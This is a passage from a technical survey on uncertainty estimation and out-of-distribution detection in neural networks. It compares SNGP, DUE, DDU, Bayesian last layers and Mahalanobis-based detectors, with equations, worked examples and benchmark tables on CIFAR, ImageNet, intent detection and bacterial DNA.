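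The experiments do not meet even this weak condition. The appendix of the 2020 paper gives $c = 6$ for the Wide ResNet, the image classifier in the CIFAR experiments. With $\alpha$ above 1, a block's change can cancel the original difference entirely, so no lower bound remains. Liu and colleagues found that tighter bounds on convolutional layers reduce accuracy, and they recommend searching for the smallest bound that preserves it. They also say another mechanism might explain the benefit.

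For BERT, a pretrained language model, they used $c = 0.95$, which is below 1, but applied it only to the single dense layer that processes the sentence summary. That layer has no skip connection, so limiting its norm gives no lower bound on distances either. They left the transformer layers unconstrained because they judged that pretraining already makes BERT preserve distances.

### Can convolutional networks preserve distances?

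Even a bound below 1 would not make an ordinary image classifier bi-Lipschitz. The proposition above assumes that input and output have equal dimension, and Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no function from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and the Wide ResNet's feature vector has 640 entries, so at every image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged to first order.

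One can construct a collapsed pair by taking many such steps and recomputing the directions each time. The distance travelled grows with the number of steps times their length, while the feature change grows with the number of steps times the length squared. For example, 1,000 steps of length 0.01 can cover a distance of 10 with a feature change on the order of 0.1, and 100,000 steps of length 0.0001 can cover the same distance with a feature change on the order of 0.001.

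Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the method works in practice. An image consists of coarse structure, or low spatial frequencies, and fine detail. The downsampling layers of a convolutional network lose only detail too fine for the smaller grid. Smith et al. prove that a residual block with $\alpha < 1$ preserves distances between the coarse versions of two images, provided low frequencies dominate the difference between the images. Coarse differences would then survive the whole network, while fine ones could disappear.

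They checked this on small Wide ResNets trained on FashionMNIST. Low frequencies dominated in 86% of cases for the input images but in only 18% to 54% for the feature maps inside the network, so the proof's assumption often fails. The conclusion held far more often. With a bound below 1, it held in every case. With bounds between 3 and 9, it held in at least 85% of cases, and in most blocks it always held.

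The network without any spectral normalisation did about as well, satisfying the condition in 86% of cases in one block and in all cases in the other three. This suggests that trained residual networks mostly preserve coarse distances on their own, and that spectral normalisation adds little. The guarantee also fails under deliberate search. Smith and colleagues moved an image in random directions while holding its features nearly constant, and found inputs that were far apart in pixels but almost identical in features. Low-pass filters between the blocks prevented this for coarse changes but greatly reduced accuracy.

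### SNGP's output layer

An exact Gaussian process layer would use the kernel $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$ between feature vectors and invert a matrix with one row per training example. The cost grows with the cube of the number of examples, which is impractical for 50,000 images. SNGP approximates the kernel with random Fourier features. It passes the feature vector $h$ through a fixed random layer

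$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

whose weights $W$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution and whose offsets $b$ come from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. Neither changes during training. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel value, and the approximation improves as $D$ grows. With SNGP's $D = 1{,}024$, the typical error for distant points is about 0.03.

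The logit of class $k$ is then $\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, so the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with a bell-shaped prior on its weights $\beta_k$. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, and spectral normalisation follows each step. In the last epoch, SNGP computes how uncertain the weights are with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the loss. The inverse covariance, or precision matrix, is

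$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i} a_{i,k}\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top, \qquad a_{i,k} = \hat p_{i,k} - \hat p_{i,k}^{\,2}$$

Each training example reduces the model's uncertainty in the direction of its own features. The weight $a_{i,k}$ is 0.25 for an example with a predicted probability $\hat p_{i,k}$ of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one at 0.99, so examples near the class boundary contribute much more than easy ones. After one pass through the data, SNGP inverts the precision matrix once and stores the result.

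To predict, SNGP runs the network once and computes the mean logit $\Phi^\top\beta_k$ and the variance $\Phi^\top\hat\Sigma_k\Phi$. The 2020 version draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages their softmax outputs, which takes hardly any computation because the network itself runs only once. The 2022 version uses a formula instead:

$$p(y\mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \pi/8$$

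For inputs far from the training data, the forecast moves towards uniform because the mean logits approach zero and their variance rises to its maximum. The change in the mean logits probably has the larger effect. With the unit prior above, the variance cannot go much beyond 1, so the denominator stays near or below 1.18. If two classes have logits that differ by 3, a denominator of 1.18 lowers the probability of the likelier class only from 0.95 to 0.93. The 2022 version can strengthen the effect of the variance, since it fits the variance's overall scale on held-out data.

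### SNGP against a ten-member ensemble

Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean images, corrupted images and two OOD datasets. They also trained versions with only one of SNGP's two changes. They measured OOD detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect AUPR is 1, and its chance level, unlike AUROC's, is the share of OOD images in the combined test set. All values are averages over ten training runs.

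| Method | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.91 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.20 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.58 ms |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.25 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.10 ms |

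SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting both sets of foreign images and took about a sixth of the time per image. The ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images and slightly more accurate on clean ones (96.6% against 95.9%). Neither the distance-aware output layer nor the distance-preserving features improved calibration alone, but together they nearly halved the calibration error on corrupted images. This supports the claim that the output layer needs those features.

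The choice of score helped SNGP. Liu and colleagues ranked images by

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

where $f_k$ are the logits. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, whereas this score also uses their size. They applied it to every method but chose it because it worked better for distance-aware models.

The 2022 paper repeats the comparison with a more familiar setup, ranking images by their largest softmax probability and measuring AUROC. The first three numeric columns below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

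| Method | Corrupted ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Corrupted ECE | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.258 | 0.799 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.268 | 0.798 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.059 | 0.835 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.060 | 0.846 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.146 | 0.812 |

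Here the Gaussian process layer accounts for almost all of the gain. Spectral normalisation alone leaves the ordinary network's results unchanged, and adding it to the Gaussian process layer makes a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that residual networks preserve coarse distances without spectral normalisation. SNGP beats the ensemble on far-OOD images, but the ensemble does better on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

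On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues tested only accuracy and calibration. SNGP's calibration error was 0.013, compared with 0.032 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.017 for the ensemble. But the ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images, at 44.9% compared with 41.1% for SNGP.

An ensemble of ten SNGP networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.967 on SVHN and 0.920 on CIFAR-100, better than either SNGP or ensembling alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two methods correcting different faults, since ensemble members differ most near class boundaries and the Gaussian process layer lowers confidence far from the training data.

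### Intent detection and bacterial DNA

A chatbot must recognise requests that it cannot handle. The CLINC dataset tests this with 150 intents, 150 training sentences for each, and 1,500 sentences that match none of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only on sentences that match an intent, then measured how well its uncertainty distinguished such sentences from those that match none.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | NLL | Time per sentence |
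|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 0.024 | 3.559 | 10.42 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.922 | 0.037 | 3.565 | 17.36 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 | 0.075 | 3.594 | 18.93 ms |
| SNGP | 0.969 | 0.014 | 1.218 | 17.36 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.013 | 1.062 | 84.46 ms |

SNGP matched the ensemble in about a fifth of the time per sentence. In the ablations, neither spectral normalisation nor the Gaussian process layer improved the negative log-likelihood alone, but together they cut it by two-thirds. This is puzzling because the spectral normalisation covered only one dense layer without a skip connection, and distance preservation cannot account for an effect of that size. Limiting the size of the vectors that enter the Gaussian process layer may matter more, since the kernel's decay depends on their scale, but the experiments do not test this.

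The 2022 paper adds a task in which a network learns to classify DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, and the OOD inputs come from 60 classes that scientists discovered later. Spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process layer helped about equally here, with spectral normalisation alone raising AUROC from 0.640 to 0.658 and the Gaussian process layer alone raising it to 0.654. SNGP reached 0.672 and the ensemble 0.671. All of these are poor detectors, because even at an AUROC of 0.67 a detector gives a new bacterium a lower OOD score than a known one about a third of the time.

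### DUE: inducing points in place of random features

The random Fourier features give SNGP a fixed number of weights. Every training example adds to the precision matrix, so with enough examples the variance shrinks everywhere, including far from the data. For example, if the prior precision is 1 and each example adds only 0.001 to the precision in the direction that matters for some distant input, the variance there is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 after 1,000 examples and about 0.001 after a million. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional regression problem, where SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between two clusters was wide with 1,000 training points but as narrow as on the data with a million.

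They computed the precision matrix as an exact sum over the dataset. The 2020 version of SNGP used a moving average over minibatches, which settles at the contribution of one typical minibatch instead of growing with the dataset. The objection therefore applies more directly to the 2022 version, which recommends the exact sum.

DUE avoids the problem with inducing points, a small set of $m$ learned locations in feature space that stand in for the whole dataset. The model learns a mean and a covariance $S$ for the function's values at these points. Its variance at an input $x$ is

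$$\text{var}(x) = k(x,x) - k_m^\top K_{mm}^{-1}(K_{mm} - S)K_{mm}^{-1}k_m$$

where $k_m$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and the inducing points, and $K_{mm}$ those between the points themselves. Far from all of them, $k_m$ approaches zero and the variance returns to its prior value $k(x,x)$, however many examples the model has seen.

On a similar one-dimensional problem, Liu and colleagues instead found a weakness in the inducing-point approximation, whose mean did not return to zero between the clusters. Their random-feature layer followed an exact Gaussian process apart from some ripples. They say the plot does not establish which approximation is better.

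Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process in this way, predates DUE, but earlier versions gave poor uncertainty estimates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which includes the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix as a complexity penalty. For two points with kernel value $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which falls from 1 when the points are unrelated to 0.02 when $k = 0.99$. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving features closer together.

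DUE counters this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It also extends spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. In ordinary trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of channels in these layers stretched distances, some by a factor of about 12. SNGP leaves these layers unconstrained. But DUE's bound is 3, so it does not satisfy the theorem's condition either.

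Training starts with clustering the features of a random sample of images and placing the inducing points at the cluster centres. The average distance between the sampled features sets the kernel's length scale. Gradient descent then adjusts the network, the inducing points and the kernel together. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, where an epoch took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. Liu and colleagues argue that such methods still require too much computation for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet.

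In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, DUE reached an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, slightly below the ordinary network's 96.2%. The AUROC of SV-DKL, an older deep kernel method, rose from 0.498, about chance level, to 0.959 when van Amersfoort and colleagues gave it DUE's feature extractor. That comparison overstates the constraint's effect, because the unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older network without skip connections. The experiment changed both the architecture and the normalisation, so it cannot separate their effects.

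### Deferring medical decisions to an expert

Since a Gaussian process can predict continuous values, DUE also works for regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on estimating how much a treatment would help a particular person. Such an estimate is reliable only if the data include similar people who received the treatment and similar people who did not. For anyone else, the model's uncertainty should be high, so that the case can be referred to an expert.

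DUE takes a person's characteristics plus a 0 or 1 for no treatment or treatment, and the estimated effect is the difference between the two predictions. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}[y_1 - y_0] = \text{Var}[y_1] + \text{Var}[y_0] - 2\,\text{Cov}[y_1,y_0]$$

The covariance matters because a model can be unsure of a person's general health and still be sure of the treatment effect. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, the variance of the effect is 0.2, whereas treating the predictions as independent would give 2. A Gaussian process provides the covariance directly, so DUE can sample both outcomes jointly after one pass through the network.

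The data come from the Infant Health and Development Program and cover about 750 cases. The outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known. A second version adds a shift between training and test data. The table shows the error on the remaining cases after the model defers 10% of cases in the original version and 50% in the shifted one, chosen either at random or by uncertainty.

| Method | Original, random | Original, by uncertainty | Shifted, random | Shifted, by uncertainty |
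|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE has the lowest error in every column, including those for random deferral, so part of its lead comes from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. The relative reduction in error from deferring by uncertainty isolates the contribution of the uncertainty estimates. On the original data, this reduction was 47% for DUE, 33% for the ensemble and 31% for dropout. On the shifted data, dropout gained most, with 45% against 36% for DUE. The benchmark, with 750 cases and low-dimensional inputs, is also very different from the image problems for which van Amersfoort and colleagues designed the distance constraint.

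### Simpler Bayesian last layers

Last-layer Laplace leaves out SNGP's random features and its constraint on the network. After ordinary training, it fits a Gaussian around the output layer's weights, using SNGP's precision formula with the feature vector $h$ in place of $\Phi$. This needs one more pass through the training data and no retraining. The variance of a logit is $h^\top\hat\Sigma h$, which is large when $h$ points in a direction that was rare among the training features. For example, if the weight variance is 0.01 for one feature and 1 for another, a feature vector of (3, 0) gives a logit variance of 0.09 and one of (0, 3) gives 9.

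This variance depends on the size and direction of the feature vector, not on its distance from the training data. In a ReLU network, both the mean logit and its standard deviation eventually grow in proportion as an input moves outwards, so the confidence levels off below 1, at a value that depends on their ratio. For a two-class model with a mean logit of $2t$ and a standard deviation of $t$, SNGP's formula gives a limiting probability of about 0.96. The method therefore prevents confidence from approaching 1, as Hein and colleagues proved it does in ordinary ReLU networks, but it can still assign high confidence to a distant input.

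A variational Bayesian last layer learns the distribution of the output weights during training instead of fitting it afterwards. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, features $\phi$, and weights with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, the loss for one example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\bar w^\top\phi)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\log\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\phi^\top S\phi}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{KL}$$

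The first two terms are the usual Gaussian loss. The third lowers the weight uncertainty in directions that the training features occupy, and the last, the divergence from the prior, keeps it near its prior value elsewhere. Every term has a closed form, so training requires no sampling. The predictive variance is $\sigma^2 + \phi^\top S\phi$, where the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. This loss does not prevent feature collapse.

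### Passing variance through the whole network

All of these methods treat only the output layer as uncertain. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution for every weight, and it normally needs many passes with different sampled weights. The probabilistic forward pass replaces the samples with arithmetic on means and variances. For an independent weight $w$ and activation $a$, the product has mean $\mu_w\mu_a$ and variance

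$$\sigma_w^2\mu_a^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_a^2$$

A weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, multiplied by an activation with mean 3 and variance 0.5, gives a product with mean 6 and variance 2.95. Each layer sums such terms, approximates the result as Gaussian and passes it to the next layer. A single pass produces a mean and a variance for every logit, which can then be used to sample predictions and compute mutual information with little computation.

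Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) made this practical for small processors. They first train the network by sampling, then calibrate its uncertainty and fine-tune it with the one-pass method. Standard software lacks the necessary operations, so they wrote and tuned their own for ARM chips. They report uncertainty comparable to that of the sampled network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at speeds up to 3,900 times higher for small batches. The largest speedups probably come largely from the tuned code, since sampling methods seldom use thousands of passes. The network must store a variance as well as a mean for each weight, which doubles its size. They compare speed with a sampled Bayesian network, which is much slower than the single forward pass of SNGP or DUE.

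## Density of the training features: DDU and orthonormal certificates

DUQ and SNGP both replace the softmax with an output layer that measures distance, which changes the training procedure and adds settings to tune. In 2021 Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether that layer is necessary once the rest of the network preserves enough information about the input. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier and then estimates the density of the training data in feature space. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features fall in a low-density region.

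### Two scores from one network

Like SNGP, DDU uses a residual network with spectral normalisation. It makes two small changes to the architecture so that the features keep more information about the input. When shrinking an image, DDU averages every four pixels, whereas a standard residual network keeps one of the four. It also replaces ReLU units with leaky ones, which output a hundredth of a negative input instead of zero.

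After training, DDU runs the training set through the network once. For each class $c$ it computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the feature vectors, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the examples. The density at a feature vector $z$ is then

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

This step, known as Gaussian discriminant analysis, needs no gradient descent and no OOD examples. At test time, one forward pass gives both the feature density and the softmax entropy. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

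Suppose the feature $z$ is a single number and two equally likely classes have Gaussian features centred at 0 and 4 with unit variance. The best possible softmax gives the second class a probability of $1/(1+e^{8-4z})$.

| Feature $z$ | Density | Probability of the likelier class | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | familiar and clear |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.5 | familiar but ambiguous |
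| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | almost exactly 1 | unfamiliar |

At 10, the nearer class centre is six standard deviations away, so the density is tiny, but the other centre is so much further away that the softmax gives the nearer class nearly all the probability. DDU therefore checks the density first. If it falls below a threshold, such as the density that 99% of the training images exceed, the softmax output is not trustworthy. Otherwise, high softmax entropy means the input is ambiguous.

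How well DDU separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones depends on how far apart the classes are. With unit-variance Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, the density at the midpoint would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 100,000 times lower than at a centre. DDU would probably flag an ambiguous input there as unfamiliar. The method works best when the training set contains ambiguous examples, which widen the Gaussians.

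### Why one softmax cannot do both jobs

Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if a deep ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty well, the softmax entropy of a single member cannot do so reliably. Suppose the ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one, but the mutual information is 0.1 bits for the ambiguous input and 0.6 bits for the unfamiliar one. The members' entropies then average 0.9 and 0.4 bits. At least one member must therefore have an entropy at least 0.5 bits lower for the unfamiliar input than for the ambiguous one, and a network trained alone could be that member.

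DDU keeps the softmax for class probabilities, although the Gaussians could also supply them, because the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie are generally not the ones that best predict the labels. On CIFAR-10, class probabilities from the Gaussians gave almost the same accuracy as the softmax (95.9% against 96.0%) but nearly twice the calibration error (0.041 against 0.022). Keeping the softmax also allows temperature scaling, which leaves the density unchanged.

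The DDU paper demonstrates its two scores, softmax entropy and feature density, on Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with as many ambiguous digits as clear ones. The ambiguous digits were made by blending a generative model's internal codes for two different digits. The out-of-distribution images were pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, softmax entropy separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only 0.830, because ambiguous digits and clothing both had high entropy. Feature density reached 0.999. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older networks without residual connections, density reached 0.714 and 0.890. These networks also differ from the ResNet in depth and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance preservation.

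### Detection results

The main experiment used a Wide ResNet and averaged results over 25 training runs. The first three columns show the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The five-member ensemble appears twice, once with the entropy of its averaged prediction as the score and once with the mutual information.

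| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

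DDU beat the other single-model methods on every pair. It roughly matched the ensemble on all pairs except CIFAR-100 against SVHN, a far-OOD pair, where DDU was clearly better. DDU was as accurate as an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but the ensemble was more accurate than DDU on both datasets, by 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100. The margins depend on the architecture. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU beat the softmax by about 0.01 on SVHN, compared with 0.034 for the Wide ResNet.

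DDU's largest lead came on ImageNet against ImageNet-O. With a ResNet-50, it reached an AUROC of 0.713. The softmax scored 0.514, and an ensemble of three scored 0.603 by entropy and 0.624 by mutual information. Much of this gap comes from how ImageNet-O was built. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) collected photographs from outside the ImageNet categories and kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. The dataset therefore consists of images on which softmax confidence fails, which gives an advantage to scores that don't use the softmax. The result still shows that features can retain evidence of unfamiliarity that the softmax output loses.

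### Active learning and segmentation

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU in active learning. At each step, they added the five most uncertain digits from a pool to the training set and retrained the network. On clean digits, the softmax network needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy and DDU needed 160. An ensemble of three needed 155 with mutual information and 185 with entropy, but each round took three times as much training.

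The difference was larger in the pool of mostly ambiguous digits on which DUQ did badly. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax network never exceeded about 50%. SNGP was also much less accurate than DDU. The softmax network, DUQ and SNGP keep selecting for labeling digits that nobody could classify with confidence.

DDU also extends to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Fitting a Gaussian for each class at each pixel position would take too many parameters, but features of the same class were similar at different positions in the image, so one Gaussian per class was enough. On Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, a prediction took 264 milliseconds with DDU, 876 with an ensemble of three and 1,577 with five dropout passes. The softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where the correct label is ambiguous. In one image the density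 was low across a large patch that the network had misclassified, while the entropy there was high only at the edges.

### What spectral normalisation contributes

The ablations separate the effect of the density score from that of spectral normalisation. The table shows the AUROC of Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (first two columns) and CIFAR-100 (last two).

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
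|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, no spectral normalisation | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Density, no spectral normalisation | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Density, with spectral normalisation | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

On three of the four pairs, replacing the entropy with the density gave much or all of the gain. Spectral normalisation then added 0.018 on one, 0.004 on another and nothing on the third. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation, which agrees with Smith and colleagues' measurements on residual networks. On the fourth pair, in the last column, the density was worse than the softmax until spectral normalisation raised it by 0.05, so the constraint can matter a good deal on harder pairs.

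In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, spectral normalisation changed the density's AUROC by less than 0.004 on every pair, and an ensemble of VGG networks did better than the density on CIFAR-10. The bi-Lipschitz theory predicts this.

Fitting the Gaussians to the features of a trained SNGP network tests whether SNGP's output layer is the weak point. On SVHN, the AUROC rose from SNGP's 0.940 to 0.965, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.911 to 0.900. Fitting them to features from ordinary softmax training gave better results on both.

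### Are the features Gaussian?

DDU assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud in feature space. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this assumption on large pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from a class centre in units of the class's spread in each direction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the findings are relevant to DDU, although the paper's detector shares one covariance matrix among all classes.

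In several strong networks, the lengths of the feature vectors varied widely, both within and between classes, whereas Gaussian features in a thousand dimensions would have nearly the same length within a class. The detector rated images with short feature vectors as familiar regardless of their content, so it often accepted plain black or single-colour images. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting lowered the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 models. For a few networks whose features were already close to Gaussian, this made little difference or worsened the results.

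In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) applied the same normalisation during training and substantially improved results on DDU's benchmark. Müller and Hein note that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work as an add-on for networks already trained on ImageNet, so DDU's changes to training may be necessary at that scale.

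Researchers disagree about whether tighter class clusters help OOD detection. According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, features that concentrate around their class means improve detection but generalise less well. Ray's CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier, found that pulling features towards their class centres made detection worse. Tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs can land, but the network may discard the information it needs to map those inputs there.

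### Inputs close to the known classes

DDU also needs OOD inputs to fall in regions of low density. Near-OOD inputs are less likely to do so because the network has learned features that distinguish its own classes, and a pickup truck shares most of them with a truck. This shows in the results above, where DDU's AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-10 drops from 0.979 on house numbers to 0.913 on CIFAR-100.

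In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced part of the problem to the number of dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each direction in feature space. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the distance for both datasets and obscured the difference.

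An idealised calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an OOD input deviates by three standard deviations in one direction and looks ordinary in all others. A score based on that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.97. With 640 directions, the sum of squared deviations for an ordinary input averages 640 with a standard deviation of about 36. The OOD input's deviation adds only 9, so the AUROC falls to about 0.57. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the distance also gives the greatest weight to the directions in which the training features vary least, whether or not these are informative.

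To remedy this, Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it from the distance to each class's Gaussian. The contributions of directions that carry no class information then nearly cancel. This raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.531 to 0.690 on the bacterial DNA task. The softmax, the simplest baseline, reached 0.801 and 0.665, so the corrected method was only slightly better.

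Training can also worsen detection. Between an early and a late stage of training, the DNA network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. On images, pretraining on large datasets helped far more than the remedy did. With the plain distance, a fine-tuned vision transformer reached an AUROC of 0.944 in distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

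### Enough examples to fit the covariances

A covariance matrix computed from $n$ examples has variance in at most $n-1$ directions. The Wide ResNet's feature vector has 640 entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough, but CIFAR-100 has 500, so each class's covariance matrix has at least 141 directions with no variance. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has the same problem, with 2,048 features and about 1,300 images per class. These matrices have no inverse, so the density is undefined unless one adds a small constant to the variances.

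The constant then largely determines the score. If it is $10^{-6}$, a deviation of 0.01 in one of the empty directions lowers the log density by 50. Mukhoti and colleagues' own check shows signs of this. They trained a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, on increasing fractions of Dirty-MNIST and measured the average log density of the test images. It was about −3 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the data (about 120 images per class) and −1,279 with 10% (about 1,200 per class). Most of this rise probably occurred because 120 images per class are too few to determine the covariances, although Mukhoti and colleagues interpret it as epistemic uncertainty falling with more data.

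Sharing one covariance matrix among the classes would avoid the problem, and detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) still do so. Separate matrices nevertheless worked better for DDU on most dataset pairs, so they evidently carry useful information even though they are singular. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet, they gave an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.689 for a shared matrix. The shared matrix did better on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.925 against 0.875 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

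Separate matrices also take up memory. For CIFAR-10 they hold about 4 million numbers, far fewer than the network has weights. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50 they hold 4.2 billion, which takes about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with about 0.1 gigabytes for the network and 0.5 for an ensemble of five.

### Orthonormal certificates

If a class's training features do not vary in some directions, a deviation in those directions is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. An older method, from *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018), uses only this signal. It trains a set of linear functions, called certificates, to output zero on the features of every training example. On an unfamiliar input, some of the outputs should differ from zero.

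Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector from a network that has already been trained, and let each column of the matrix $C$ be one certificate. The training objective is

$$\min_C\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(C^\top\phi(x_i),\, 0\big) + \lambda\,\lVert C^\top C - I\rVert$$

and the epistemic score is $\lVert C^\top\phi(x)\rVert^2$. Without the second term, $C = 0$ would be a perfect and useless solution. The term pushes the certificates to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other, so that each tests a different direction. The network itself does not change, and the method works for regression as well as classification.

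With squared error as the loss $\ell$, the certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least. Suppose the features have two entries and always lie on the line where the two are equal. The certificate is then $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. A training point at (3, 3) scores 0 and an input at (3, 1) scores 2. But an input at (100, 100) also scores 0, although no training point is near it. A Gaussian fitted to the same features would flag it. This limitation matches a condition in Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's theorem, that certificates can detect OOD inputs only if those inputs vary in directions in which the training data do not.

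They tested the method on a near-OOD problem by splitting each of four image datasets into five training classes and five unseen classes. The table shows the AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training points | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
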